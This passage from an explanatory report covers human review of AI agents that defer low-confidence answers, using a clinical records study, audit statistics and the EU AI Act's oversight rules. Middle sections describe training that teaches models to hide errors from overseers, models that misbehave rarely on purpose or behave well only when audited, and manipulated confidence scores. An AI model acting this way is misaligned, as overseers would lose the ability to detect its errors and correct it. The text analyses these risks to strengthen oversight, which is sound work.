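The study tested this with 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers below the confidence threshold were to go to a clinician. The table shows five of the agents at a target of 76%.

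| Agent | Share sent to review | Estimated success | 95% lower bound | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | cannot qualify |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. The held-out test matters because an agent's estimated success can be above the target while the lower bound is not, as happened with GLM-5.2. That agent sent so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers could not make up the difference. Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, but one did so only by sending every case to a human.

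No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received, though they acknowledge that the cases sent to review may be harder. When they lowered the assumed accuracy to 80% and repeated the analysis over 31 targets, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%. The last column of the table is therefore the most useful, because a hospital can compare it with its own measurements.

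The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on cases where the AI was nearly always wrong. Their task was different, but if reviewers here were right 62% of the time, none of the 16 policies would have qualified. Deferral could still have helped, because Sonnet 5 was probably right on a little under half of the answers it sent to review, compared with about 84% of those it kept. Reviewers at 62% would raise overall success from about 72% to 77%, but the lower bound would be 74%, short of the target.

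The share needing review also depends on what counts as success. About 22% of the agents' runs had a disqualifying defect in how they reached the answer, even if the answer was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average share rose from 53% to 70%.

### When the mix of cases changes

A threshold can stop working when the mix of cases changes, even if the model's error rate on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose 90% of accepted cases are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are unusual, with an error rate of 11%. Selective risk is then 2%. If unusual cases grow to 40% of those accepted, selective risk rises to 5%.

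A designer who has measured both kinds separately can still claim that selective risk will stay at or below 11% for any mix of the two. Measuring each kind separately takes more audits. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% on each of ten kinds, an auditor needs about 530 error-free cases of each kind, or 5,300 in total. Even then, the claim does not cover kinds of cases that nobody thought to sample.

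The reviewers' performance also needs to be measured separately. If unfamiliar cases cut coverage from 90% to 80%, the queue doubles and contains more cases of kinds the reviewers have rarely seen. A test run the previous year with planted cases would not show how well reviewers handle these changes.

Chatrath and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of case and the version of the system they tested. A major change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires a new test. They leave open how a company should monitor a running system to notice when it needs a new test.

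### When training rewards satisfying the overseers

Training on human approval can also change which errors a model makes, because it discourages only the errors that people notice. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases before training and overseers notice four-fifths of those errors, while after training it is wrong on 7% of cases and they notice only one-seventh of the errors. The total error rate has fallen, but unnoticed errors have risen from 2% to 6% of cases.

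| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 7% |
| Error rate the overseers see | 8% | 1% |
| Share of errors they notice | 80% | 14% |

An audit by the same overseers would show an eightfold improvement. Correcting for the detection rate measured before training would still put the error rate at about 1.3%, when the true rate is 7%. The team has to measure the detection rate again after every training run, using correct answers from a source that did not influence the training.

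Planted cases should also be adversarial. A separate team could train a model to get harmful proposals past the reviewers and record how many get through. If the reviewers catch 95%, the result supports a claim about attackers with that model's skill and methods. A more capable model might find a weakness that the team missed.

Random audits are weak against a model that misbehaves rarely and on purpose. If it misbehaves in one of every 100,000 accepted cases, an audit of 3,000 accepted cases has only a 3% chance of including one. A model that can recognise an audit could also behave well throughout it.

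The confidence score can also be manipulated. The manipulation that Rabanser describes can hide a model's errors as well as deny service. The proposed defence combines calibration checks with cryptographic proof that the answers come from the model the auditor checked. The calibration checks still require the correct answers for the affected cases.

If nobody can supply those answers, a designer using this kind of training cannot support a claim that the system's error is low. The designer may still be able to support a narrower claim. For example, a company can show that its agent has no means of making a payment above a fixed amount, even if the reviewers approve it.

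### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

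According to the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter when their mistakes are unrelated and half when they miss the same ones.

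These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared, so companies still lack an agreed test of effective oversight.

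The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that the amendments kept the Act's core requirements. They did soften a related duty, as companies that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now have to take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues they only bought time. But Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

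The most important objection to such rules for deferral is that they assume people can detect the errors. Chatrath and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 paper on government algorithms for the warning that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. Article 14 is open to this objection because it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias also does not ensure that people resist it. In the fact-checking study, the assistant misled raters despite several warnings.

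The Act requires *effective* oversight, so a system whose reviewers cannot recognise its errors arguably breaks the rule. This reading is reasonable, but a regulator could enforce it only with measurements of how reviewers perform.

A defender could also argue that overseers are useful even if they cannot judge individual cases. They can notice a rise in complaints and switch the system off, and to do this they only need to know a safe default.

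Another defence is that oversight makes a named person accountable. That may encourage care, but it is unfair to reviewers who had no way to find the error, and it can shift blame away from the company that designed the scheme. A company could answer much of the criticism by publishing how accurate its reviewers and its model each are on the deferred cases.
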